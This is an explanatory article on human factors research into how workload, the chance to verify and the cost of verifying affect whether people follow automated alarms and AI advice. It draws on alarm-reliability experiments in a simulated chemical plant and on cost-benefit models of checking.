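# How workload, the chance to verify and the cost of verifying affect whether people follow automated advice

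## The choice between following, ignoring and checking

An automated aid gives a person an alarm, a classification, an answer or a recommendation to act on. Examples include smoke detectors, cockpit warnings, programs that alert doctors to risky prescriptions, and chatbots that answer questions. All of them make mistakes, and in most workplaces a person still makes the final decision. That person can follow the aid, ignore it, or look for other evidence first. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tried to find out what affects this choice.

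*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments in which a total of 256 people worked in a computer simulation of a chemical plant's control room. About six containers a minute passed a control station, where an automatic system assessed the product inside. The system showed a green light if the molecular weight seemed in order and a red light if it seemed too high. After a red light, the operator had five seconds either to click a button that sent the container back for rework or to let it go. Some of the red lights were false, and some bad containers got a green light. The operators also had other jobs to do on the same screen.

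When the light is red, an operator with access to other data on the container can send the container back at once, let it pass, or look at the data before deciding. A check means looking at other evidence to find out whether the aid is right. Researchers also call this "verification" or a "cross-check". Manzey and colleagues describe the choice as two decisions in sequence. The operator first judges how likely the red light is to be correct. If that seems very likely or very unlikely, the operator acts on the judgment without checking. If the likelihood falls in between, the operator may check the other data, which takes time away from other tasks.

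### One device, two plants

Engineers describe an alarm by its hit rate, the share of real problems that set it off, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless events that do. In the Berlin simulation these rates were 0.8 and 0.4, so the system caught four in five bad containers and also flagged two in five good ones.

Neither number is what the operator needs. Someone looking at a red light wants to know how often red lights are true, and that share is the positive predictive value, or PPV. The matching figure for the green light, the share of "all clear" signals that are true, is the negative predictive value, or NPV:

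PPV = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

NPV = true all-clears / (true all-clears + missed problems)

Both depend on the base rate, the share of all events that are critical, which is not a property of the device. For example, in a plant where 5 of every 100 containers are bad, the system catches 4 of the bad ones and misses 1. It also flags 38 of the 95 good containers and passes the other 57, so the operator sees 42 red lights, of which 4 are correct. The same device, with the same settings, could also be used in a plant where 81 of every 100 containers are bad.

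| Per 100 containers (rounded) | 5 are bad | 81 are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, container bad | 4 | 65 |
| Red light, container good | 38 | 8 |
| Green light, container good | 57 | 11 |
| Green light, container bad | 1 | 16 |
| PPV (share of red lights that are true) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| NPV (share of green lights that are true) | 0.98 | 0.41 |

As the share of bad containers rises, red lights become more reliable and green lights less so. In the plant with few bad containers, only one red light in ten is correct, while a green light is almost always correct. When a third of the containers are bad, a red light is correct half the time (a PPV of 0.50) and a green light 86% of the time. In the plant with many bad containers, nine red lights in ten are correct, but a green light is wrong more often than right.

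The general formula shows why:

PPV = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

When harmless events vastly outnumber real problems, even a small false alarm rate produces more false alarms than there are real problems. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard medical example, a mammogram with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, then of every 1,000 women about 8 get a true positive result and 99 a false one, so only about 7% of positive results are true. When people are given these figures and asked how likely a positive result is to be true, many of them, including physicians, answer with the hit rate.

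Most safety alarms have a low positive predictive value (PPV) because the events they guard against are rare and designers set them to go off easily to avoid misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) make this point about air traffic conflict alerts in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. A low PPV therefore doesn't prove that a device is badly built.

People do better when they learn the PPV by working with an alarm than when they have to calculate it. In Wiczorek and Manzey's *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (2010), 56 people practised on 100 containers in the simulated plant, with a signal after every wrong decision, and then estimated how often the alarm had been right. Their estimates rose almost in a straight line with the true PPV, but were somewhat too high at 0.1 and somewhat too low at 0.7 and 0.9.

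### Compliance and reliance

A red light and a green light from one device can differ this much in value, so a person may sensibly treat them differently. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting as an alarm says, from reliance, which is staying passive because the aid is silent or shows that all is well. According to Meyer, compliance should depend mainly on the PPV and reliance mainly on the NPV. An operator in the plant where 5% of containers are bad has good reason to rely and little reason to comply, and the reverse is true where 81% are bad.

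Reliance is harder to observe than compliance because it consists of not acting. Meyer first suggested the distinction after an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which students searched for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. The students adjusted only partly to how valid the warnings were and kept responding to warnings that were not valid at all.

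Researchers disagree about how separate people's responses to an aid's alarms are from their responses to its silence. Manzey and colleagues saw no obvious sign in their data that false alarms weakened reliance on the aid's silence, though they had not designed the experiments to test this. They also cite studies in which frequent false alarms made people doubt the aid's silence as well as its alarms.

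After many false alarms, people tend to answer slowly or stop answering, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. This is dangerous in a plant where an unanswered alarm can end in an explosion, but it isn't necessarily thoughtless. Wiczorek and Manzey point out that ignoring alarms that are probably false leaves more time for other tasks. If operators can't check alarms, and following a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a true one, they will be right most often if they follow every alarm when more than half are true (a PPV above one half) and ignore every alarm when fewer than half are. Following all alarms or ignoring all of them is called extreme responding. Some people use probability matching instead. If they learn that 80% of alarms are true, they follow about 80% of them, even though they can't tell which ones are false.

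### Errors, automation bias and overreliance

Missing a problem because an automated aid did not report it is an omission error, and acting on the aid's wrong advice is a commission error. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured both in a simulated flight. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction 6 times. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always right.

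Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. The aid still helped overall, since its users responded correctly to about 89% of events, against 84% for the others. They expected it to make some errors, estimating its accuracy at roughly 82% when it was actually 94%. The correct reading was on the screen, but the continuous tracking task took most of their attention. The counts don't show whether they failed to look at the gauges or looked and followed the aid anyway.

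Skitka's group called the tendency behind such errors automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition of it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Under this definition, people can show automation bias only when they have other information they could check. An operator who follows a false red light with no other data to consult has made an error but does not show automation bias. If the PPV is 0.90, following the light was still the best choice available.

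Overreliance is a broader term for accepting an aid's output when it is wrong, whatever the reason. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace it to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, which distinguished misuse of automation from disuse, the rejection of useful help. Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance as something people do, distinct from the trust they feel. People may also rely on an aid to save time or reduce their workload. The Berlin data fit this distinction between reliance and trust. Wiczorek and Manzey found that the share of alarms people answered followed their estimate of the PPV, and that their trust ratings did not account for the link.

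### From control rooms to AI advice

Much of the early work came from process control and aviation, where investigators had traced a significant number of accidents and incidents to wrong responses to alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support, software that advises doctors on diagnoses and prescriptions. Experiments on advice from AI models came afterwards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 that objectively measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, most of them published between 2023 and 2025.

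Over time, researchers stopped tying "reliance" to a system's silence. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, it means accepting AI advice rather than rejecting it, though they consider its definitions and measures still fragmented. *RelEYEance* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tracked people's eyes during a monitoring task, treats appropriate reliance as a good trade-off between deciding fast and verifying the AI's suggestions. "Following" is a plainer word for accepting advice of any kind, and using it leaves "reliance" free for Meyer's narrower sense.

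Studies also measure reliance differently. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) shows that several of a dozen formulas from this literature count only how often the person's final answer matches the AI's. By these formulas, a doctor who would have reached the same diagnosis alone counts as relying on the AI. To distinguish following from agreement, experimenters have to record what the person thought before the advice appeared, and even then, cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start remain ambiguous. High agreement in an AI study is therefore weak evidence that people skipped a check.

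### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

When someone accepts bad advice without checking it, the usual explanation is that the person was too busy. That can mean several different things.

People who don't check an alarm may have no way to do so. Manzey and colleagues mention remote smoke detectors and in-flight icing alerts, where the person has no other data to compare with the alarm, so more time or diligence would not help.

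Where other data exist, checking the advice against them takes time or effort, or reduces output on other work. A glance at a gauge takes a second, while finding and reading a court decision that a chatbot has cited can take much of an hour. Whether the check is worthwhile also depends on how likely the aid is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do.

Workload is the demand that all of a person's concurrent tasks make on their attention and time. A high workload can make a check harder to justify, because ten seconds spent on the data are ten seconds lost to other tasks, while an operator with nothing else to do loses nothing by checking. It can also prevent a check without the operator weighing this loss, if their attention never reaches the gauge. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency, the slack monitoring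 of an automated system, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. In the Berlin experiments, the researchers varied in turn whether a check was possible, how much effort it took and how much other work there was, so the effects can be compared.

Time pressure is a limit on the time available for a decision. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, an article on liability for medical AI, lists it separately from high workload among the conditions that make automation bias more likely, and either can occur without the other. A doctor with ten patients waiting may have no deadline for answering one drug alert, and can look the drug up by making the other patients wait longer. A driver on an empty road who hears a collision warning has little else to do, but may have only a second to brake. Reducing the workload would give the doctor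 more time to check the alert, but it would not give the driver any more time to react.

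## When a check is worth its cost

A single calculation of what a person stands to lose can include how often an aid is right, the cost of a check, how much other work is waiting and how much time there is. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed an alarm and the person watching it as a single detection system, and argued that designers should set the alarm with that person's workload in mind. Meyer analysed how people ought to respond to warnings, given how often the warnings are right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) applied cost-benefit reasoning to AI advice and counted mental effort among the costs. The formulas below simplify these ideas and don't appear in this form in any of the three works.

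### The average loss from each choice

Let p be the chance that an alarm is true, which is its PPV. Ignoring a true alarm costs M, acting on a false one costs F, and a check that always gives the right answer costs k. Correct decisions cost nothing. The average losses are:

Following: (1 − p) × F

Ignoring: p × M

Checking: k

A person who follows the alarm loses F only when it is false, and a person who ignores it loses M only when it is true. A person who checks never makes a mistake but pays k every time. Checking is therefore the best choice when it costs less than either alternative:

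Check if k < the smaller of p × M and (1 − p) × F

If no check is possible, following is better than ignoring when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

Follow if p > F / (F + M)

When the two mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is one half. Probability matching does worse than this rule. If 70% of alarms are true, someone who follows every alarm is right 70% of the time, while someone who follows a random 70% of them is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

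In the simulated chemical plant, operators gained two points for a correct decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one. Either mistake left them four points worse off than a correct decision, so M = F = 4. The last column of the table shows how the results change if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

| PPV (p) | Loss from following | Loss from ignoring | Highest price worth paying for a check | Same, if a miss costs 40 |
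|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With equal losses, a check is worth most when half the alarms are true, because a person who guesses is then wrong most often. If a miss loses 40 points, a check on an alarm with a PPV of 0.1 is worth up to 3.6 points, compared with 0.4 when losses are equal. Without a check, the threshold for following falls from 0.5 to 4/44, or about 0.09, so an operator should act on such an alarm even though nine in ten are false. The larger loss doesn't change the value of a check at PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9, because the operator would follow those alarms anyway and a check can only prevent needless rework.

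The same reasoning applies to green lights. An operator who relies on a green light with an NPV of 0.98 has a 2% chance of missing a bad container. If each miss loses four points, checking that light is worth at most 0.08 points. At an NPV of 0.72, checking is worth at most 1.12 points.

Under this rule, a person should ignore an alarm if p is below k/M, follow it if p is above 1 − k/F, and check it if p is in between. If a check costs one point and each mistake costs four, checking is best when p is between 0.25 and 0.75. If a check costs two points, this range disappears.

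Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to withhold a treatment, order a test or treat at once. Pauker and Kassirer derived the two thresholds for that decision in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), accounting for the test's risks and errors. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that a rule with two thresholds is also best for someone who has an easily obtained but fallible score for a piece of AI reasoning and can accept the reasoning, reject it or spend more resources on a stronger check.

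### What a check costs in time

When the main cost of a check is time taken from other work, its price is:

k = seconds the check takes × value of one second of other work

The Berlin experiments allow a rough estimate of how many points operators lost by checking an alarm. Operators also ordered chemicals, earning 1.5 points for each correct order. Those who could not check alarms, and whose alarms were true half the time or less, sent about 75 correct orders in a 13-minute block. That is about 112 points in 780 seconds, or 0.14 points a second. In the second experiment a check took about eight seconds, so by this estimate an operator lost about 1.15 points by making one. In the third a check took about 14 seconds and lost the operator about 2 points, so it was worth considering only when half the alarms were true.

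Each check may actually have lost operators fewer points. In the second experiment, operators with the same alarms checked most of them, 40 or more a block, but sent only about 14 fewer orders than those who could not check, perhaps because they worked faster between checks. That is a loss of roughly half a point per check, though the estimate is approximate because it compares different groups of people. On either estimate, an eight-second check is worthwhile for alarms with a PPV of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, but not for those with a PPV of 0.1 or 0.9.

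More work raises k if it makes each second more valuable. In the fourth experiment, operators had a third task that earned them 7.5 points for every completed exchange of coolant, so the same eight seconds could now delay points from two sources. Extra work that can wait without loss would not raise k.

A deadline can make a check impossible. If a check takes eight seconds and the decision is due in five, the person has to follow or ignore the alarm without completing the check. The five-second limit in the simulation did not have this effect, because it applied only to starting a check. Once operators had opened the data, they could take as long as they needed.

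*When Should Users Check?* (2025) calculates how often a person should confirm the work of an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps. The calculation includes only time, but the paper notes that real decisions also depend on the harm an error could do. It suggests mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

People who ignore an AI's advice often have to do the task alone, so checking the advice is attractive only if it takes less effort than the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues use this to explain why many experiments found that showing people an AI's reasons did not reduce overreliance. For example, reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a comprehension question can take about as much effort as reading the passage.

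### Checks that can miss an error

Few checks are perfect, and people sometimes look at the right evidence and still miss the error. Suppose that a check catches a share q of wrong advice and never leads the person to reject correct advice. Someone who would otherwise follow the advice still loses F whenever the check fails, so the check saves only q × (1 − p) × F on average:

Check if k < q × (1 − p) × F

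If 90% of alarms are true and following a false one loses four points, a perfect check is worth 0.4 points, but one that catches half the false alarms is worth only 0.2. A check also catches fewer false alarms when a deadline leaves time for only part of it, and it can catch fewer when it uses evidence similar to the alarm's. Sorkin and Woods modelled the person and the alarm as observing partly correlated, noisy signals, so whatever misleads the alarm may also mislead the person.

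People can also choose how thoroughly to check. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models a worker who reads an AI's draft to look for an error. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but 600 minutes to deal with later if the worker misses it, so finding it saves 590 minutes. If there is an error, the worker has about a one in five chance of finding it in the first minute of reading, so that minute saves about 118 minutes on average. Reading is worthwhile only if more than about one draft in 118 (0.85%) contains an error.

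Above that rate, the best reading time rises slowly, from about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts contain an error to about 16 minutes when 20% do. In both cases, a worker who reads for the best time lets an error through in about 0.85% of drafts. As long as checking is worthwhile, a more accurate AI saves this worker time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through.

These results assume that the worker knows the error rate. If 10% of drafts contain an error but the worker believes that only 1% do, the worker spends about 12 minutes less on each draft but loses about 33 minutes per draft overall, once the time lost to missed errors is included. A person can correctly weigh the time spent checking against the time lost to errors and still check too little because they underestimate how often the aid is wrong.

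### What the model predicts

If people choose as the formulas recommend, each of the conditions should have a distinct effect.

| Condition | Predicted effect |
|---|---|
| No check is possible | People follow every alarm if p is above F / (F + M) and ignore every alarm if it is below |
| A check is possible | People check most when p is near F / (F + M), and still follow or ignore alarms at the extremes if the check costs enough |
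| The check takes longer | Checking declines, starting with alarms that are almost always true or almost always false |
| Other work becomes more valuable | Checking declines as it would for a longer check with the same k |
| The deadline is too short for a check | People choose as if no check were possible |
| The deadline leaves enough time for a check | No effect |
| Misses become more costly | People check more of the alarms they used to ignore; without a check, they follow alarms with a lower PPV |
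| The check catches fewer errors | Checking declines even if it takes no longer |

The predictions depend on what the person deciding stands to lose, which may be much less than the employer stands to lose. Suppose that 90% of an aid's recommendations are right, and that acting on a wrong one loses the hospital 40 units and the employee only 4. A perfect check is then worth 4 units to the hospital and 0.4 to the employee, so an employee who bears the full cost of a one-unit check will skip it. Using a more general model, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show in *Delegation and Verification under AI* that workers can check too little for their employer's purposes even if they have no biases or mistaken beliefs. Small changes can also alter behavior abruptly in their model. For example, a worker who gets slightly better at detecting errors can switch from doing a task by hand to giving it to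 the AI and checking the result.

### Weighing costs, or habit and trust

The formulas describe what a person should do, but whether people choose in anything like this way is disputed. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of a check against its benefit, perhaps subconsciously, and accept advice unchecked when the effort seems greater. They point out, for example, that people rarely send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss.

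The rival account is that people follow advice out of habit, bias or misplaced trust. Seeing an answer on the screen may anchor their judgment, so that they never think the problem through themselves. An explanation may increase their trust whether or not it is correct. Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and on the rival account people accept the advice before they start to deliberate. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* emphasises the role of attention, and concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

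Much of the evidence fits both accounts. An instruction to check carefully doesn't reduce the effort of checking, so people who weigh that effort against the benefit might disregard it too. Making people wait before they see an AI's explanation reduces overreliance. Researchers introduced the delay to prompt deliberate thinking, but Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that such measures work by increasing the effort of simply accepting the advice.

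A low rate of checking doesn't by itself show that people trust AI too much. Lijo discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants used AI on a task that it handled badly. They finished faster than consultants without AI and were more often wrong. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have judged that a mistake in an experiment would do little harm. To tell these explanations apart, Lijo proposes varying the stakes or telling participants how often the AI is wrong. If participants check more once they know the error rate, a false belief about the AI's accuracy was at least part of the reason they checked so little.

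A more direct test is to change the effort a check takes or the reward for a correct answer, while leaving the aid and people's beliefs about it alone. People's reliance on the aid should change if they weigh effort against reward, but not if they follow it out of fixed habit. When Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents, overreliance fell. This is evidence against a fixed habit, but it doesn't show that people weigh effort and reward accurately. The opposite test is to offer a quick, reliable check to people who have nothing else to do and know that the aid is often wrong. If they still skip the check, saving time is a poor explanation.

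Trust does not necessarily rise with the PPV, so it can be tested separately. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, operators trusted the alarms least when half of them were true (a PPV of 0.5). They trusted them somewhat more when only one in ten was true (0.1), but answered fewer of them, as they would if they were weighing the odds. However, the operators could not check the alarms, and the experiment measured trust with a single rating.

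Both accounts predict less checking under a high workload, but they differ on which alarms people will stop checking. If people weigh the effort of a check against its benefit, they should first stop checking alarms that are almost always true or almost always false, because those checks are the least useful. If the extra work simply keeps their attention away from the data, checking should fall at every PPV.

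The cost account is hard to refute if researchers can assume any losses they like. Manzey and colleagues found that operators checked alarms that were correct 10% of the time far more often than alarms that were correct 90% of the time, although the points awarded in the experiment made both kinds of check equally valuable. The operators may have felt that a miss in a chemical plant was worse than a false alarm, whatever the points. They may also have found it easier to forgive themselves for a mistake made by following the system than for one made by ignoring it. To tell whether operators weighed such feelings along with other costs or acted on them without weighing costs at all, experimenters would have to measure how bad each mistake seemed to them, separately from how often they checked.

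## With and without a way to check

The four Berlin experiments used the same simulated plant, alarm and scoring system. Operators could not check an alarm in Experiment 1, but in Experiment 2 they could use a check that took about eight seconds and was always correct.

### The simulated control room

Manzey and colleagues recruited students, who ordered chemicals as well as judging containers. The screen showed how much of a chemical the plant had and how much it needed. The students subtracted one number from the other, typed in the result and clicked a button to order that amount. Each request stayed open for 15 seconds, and the next one appeared three seconds after an order went out, or immediately if the student clicked for it.

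The experimenters assigned participants at random to five groups. Every group had the same alarm, but the share of bad containers ranged from 5% to 81%, which gave PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The matching NPVs were 0.98, 0.93, 0.86, 0.72 and 0.41. Each participant worked with only one PPV, so all comparisons between PPVs are between different people.

Participants practised on 100 containers and estimated how often their alarm was right. The experimenters then showed them a table of the true numbers, so anyone who went on to follow alarms that were mostly false knew how unreliable they were. True and false alarms came in random order, so there was no pattern to learn.

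Participants gained or lost two points per container and gained 1.5 points per correct order. The experimenters chose these values to make the two tasks equally important, and told participants to treat them that way. The points also affected pay. Participants in Experiment 1 received 7 euros plus a bonus of up to 8 euros, and in Experiment 2 the bonus could reach 15 euros. After practice, participants in both experiments worked through two blocks of 100 containers.

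### When no check was possible

Experiment 1 had 56 participants. By the second block, operators whose alarms had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.1 followed about 16% of them, while those with PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9 followed almost all of them. The rate rose sharply between PPVs of 0.5 and 0.7. This pattern was close to the one that would have earned the most points.

At PPVs of 0.5 and below, the group averages look like probability matching, because the share of alarms each group followed was roughly the share that were true. Wiczorek and Manzey described the averages this way in 2010, in a paper that appears to cover the same 56 people. The later paper also looked at individuals and found that most were extreme responders, meaning that they either ignored or followed at least 90% of alarms. It classified everyone else as using a mixed strategy.

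| PPV | Ignored at least 90% of alarms | Mixed strategy | Followed at least 90% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 people | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Manzey and colleagues report some of these counts directly, and the rest can be calculated from their totals and the sample sizes in their statistical tests.

Group averages can mislead. At a PPV of 0.3, the five people with a mixed strategy followed 47% of alarms on average. If we count the one person who followed nearly everything as 100% and the five who ignored nearly everything as 0%, the group average is about 30%. This is also the share of alarms that were true, although most of the group were doing something quite different from matching.

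People with mixed strategies also followed more alarms than matching would predict. On average, they followed 20% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1, 66% at 0.5 and 84% at 0.7. Only four or five people used a mixed strategy in the 0.1 and 0.3 groups, so the differences there could be due to chance.

Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of them. This is an extreme cry-wolf effect, and ignoring the alarms was a sensible way to earn points. At a PPV of 0.3, someone who ignored every alarm would be right 70% of the time, while someone who followed a random 47% of them would be right only 51% of the time. Over the 47 or so alarms in a block, that makes about nine extra mistakes, a loss of 35 points, or as much as 24 orders earned. At a PPV of 0.5, following and ignoring were right equally often, but ignoring an alarm left more time for orders.

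Operators with PPVs of 0.5 or less sent more orders than the others, an average of 74.67 per block. Manzey and colleagues attribute this to the alarms these operators ignored. Part of the difference may instead be because operators with higher PPVs had more alarms to deal with. They had about 62 alarms per 100 containers at a PPV of 0.7 and 72 at 0.9, compared with 42 to 53 in the other groups.

Ignoring alarms was a good choice only because a miss was no worse than a false alarm. Manzey and colleagues note that it would not be a good choice for safety. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, give the example of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a gas blowout killed 11 workers in 2010. The rig's general safety alarm had been switched off, which may have added to the death toll.

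The other 19 people whose alarms had PPVs of 0.5 or less followed many alarms that they knew were at least as likely to be false as true. Three of them followed nearly every alarm. Manzey and colleagues suggest that such people were reluctant to ignore alarms completely and settled on a compromise between the two tasks. The way a warning is displayed can also make it harder to ignore. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants found worthless warnings particularly hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information they had to judge.

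### Other evidence on matching and extreme responding

Manzey and colleagues had expected most people whose alarms had PPVs between 0.3 and 0.7 to match their response rate to the share of true alarms. They based this on *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), in which Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students did roughly that, and about 10% responded to all alarms or none. Bliss's dissertation on these students, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), adds that the students changed their response rates modestly according to how critical an alarm was.

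In Berlin, 35 of the 56 participants were extreme responders. One possible reason is that they had practised with feedback on every mistake and had seen the true error rates. The Berlin alarms also included PPVs of 0.1 and 0.9, where matching and extreme responding are hard to tell apart, but even without those groups, 17 of the remaining 34 participants were extreme responders. Bliss later reviewed his own experiments with PPVs from 0.5 to 0.75 and found that up to 52% of participants were extreme responders when they had no information on whether an individual alarm was valid, compared with at most 12% when they did.

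Researchers outside alarm research have debated whether matching is a mistake or a reasonable search for patterns. If outcomes follow a hidden pattern, someone who varies their guesses might discover it. However, *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports that people choosing for money kept matching even when there was no pattern to find. When the experimenters described always choosing the more likely outcome, many matchers rated that strategy as better than their own. Matchers also scored lower on the cognitive reflection test, which consists of short puzzles where the intuitive answer is wrong. The paper concludes that matching is an intuitive response that people can override by thinking about the alternatives, but often don't. If this applies to alarms, some of the Berlin operators with mixed strategies might have switched to ignoring the alarms if someone had pointed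 out that this would earn them more points.

People can also respond to doubtful alarms by answering them late. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) rewarded participants both for accurate tracking on a background task and for responding quickly to warnings. Responses were mostly fast at high positive predictive values (PPVs) and mostly slow at low ones. In between, they split into a fast cluster and a slow one, so few were close to the average response time. Most responses were still fast at a PPV of 0.39, but most were slow at 0.25. The paper calls these strategies "essentially optimal" for the rewards on offer. The PPV at which people stop responding quickly therefore depends on what they lose by responding late and what they gain from the other task, and it need not be one half.

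For the Berlin operators in the group with a PPV of 0.9, most containers with a green light were bad, so the best policy was to rework every container. Only two of the ten operators reworked more than 90% of the containers with green lights. In the three groups with NPVs of 0.86 or more, everyone correctly relied on the green light almost completely.

### When a check took eight seconds

For Experiment 2, Manzey and colleagues recruited 80 new students, 16 for each PPV, and added a "check" button. After clicking it, an operator chose the container from a list and waited two seconds for a colored image of the heat inside. The image always showed whether the container was bad. The operator then clicked to rework the container or let it pass. The whole process took about eight seconds, during which the operator could not work on orders.

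When people could check the alarms, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 people whose alarms had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.1 or 0.3, only two ignored more than half of their alarms in the second block, and nobody ignored 90% or more. In Experiment 1, where people got similar alarms but couldn't check them, 12 of 23 ignored at least 90%. Across all groups, people ignored fewer alarms in the second block than in the first.

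Checking was the most common response at every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7, then fell steeply at 0.9. The experimenters had expected people to check most at a PPV of 0.5 and less at both higher and lower values, but checking declined only at the high end. Even at 0.9, only five of the 16 operators followed nearly every alarm in the second block. The others followed between 23% and 82% of their alarms without checking and checked most of the rest.

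As a result, operators made better decisions about alarms that were usually false than about alarms that were usually true. The table compares their results with the best anyone could expect without a check, by either following every alarm or ignoring them all.

| PPV | Correct decisions about alarms, best policy without a check | Correct decisions about alarms in Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 98% |
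| 0.3 | 70% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 50% | between 87% and 95% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 87% |

Because a check always led to the right decision, these percentages also show roughly how often people checked. Operators who decided correctly on 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 must have checked at least 80% of them. At a PPV of 0.7, they decided correctly on 82%, so they left between about 25% and 60% unchecked.

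Operators whose alarms had a PPV of 0.9 did slightly worse than if they had followed every alarm. They must have failed to act on some alarms, most of which were for bad containers. They had only five seconds to respond to each of their many alarms while also doing sums, so they may have been too slow to answer some of the alarms that were counted as ignored.

Other studies also suggest that people handle false alarms better when they can check whether an alarm is true. In *Dual-Task Performance as a Function of Individual Alarm Validity* (1996), Bliss, Jeans and Prioux had 100 students respond to alarms during a tracking task. Those who received live information on whether each alarm was valid responded less often than the others, but more appropriately. The Berlin check had a different effect on how many alarms people ignored without looking, but in both cases the information helped people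 tell true alarms from false ones.

In *False alerts in the ATC conflict alert system* (2009), Wickens and colleagues studied radar tracks around 497 alerts that had warned working air traffic controllers of a possible conflict between aircraft. Forty-seven percent of the alerts were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to miss a true one or respond to it late, and they often acted before the alert sounded. Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens, so they don't depend on the alert alone. That may be why they showed no cry-wolf effect, although the study compared existing facilities and did not vary what controllers could see.

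Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), write that when operators get many false alarms, ignoring them harms safety, while checking them all reduces productivity. As a possible solution, they tested alarms that show how likely a problem is. In Experiment 2, the loss of productivity appeared in the ordering task. Operators whose alarms had a positive predictive value of 0.5 or less sent an average of 60.51 correct orders per block, compared with 74.67 in Experiment 1.

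### Checking the all-clear

Operators could also check green lights, and very small differences in the lights' reliability affected how often they did. They checked almost none when the NPV was 0.98, but about 40% when it was 0.93. The same difference had no visible effect in Experiment 1, where they couldn't check, because the only way to act on a doubt about a green light was to rework the container, which would usually have been a mistake.

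Almost nobody in Experiment 2 reworked a container with a green light without checking it first, even when only 41% of green lights were correct (an NPV of 0.41). Manzey and colleagues conclude that a few misses may weaken people's reliance on the absence of an alarm more than false alarms weaken their compliance with alarms.

People also adjust how closely they watch when checking takes only a glance. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (2012), gave 65 engineering students a flight simulation with three tasks, including watching four engine gauges for malfunctions. Four groups had an alarm that missed 1, 2, 4 or 5 of every 16 malfunctions, and a fifth group had no alarm. Eye tracking showed that students whose alarm missed 5 of 16 (about 31%) spent as much time looking at the gauges as those with no alarm. Students with the two most reliable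 alarms spent much less time looking at the gauges.

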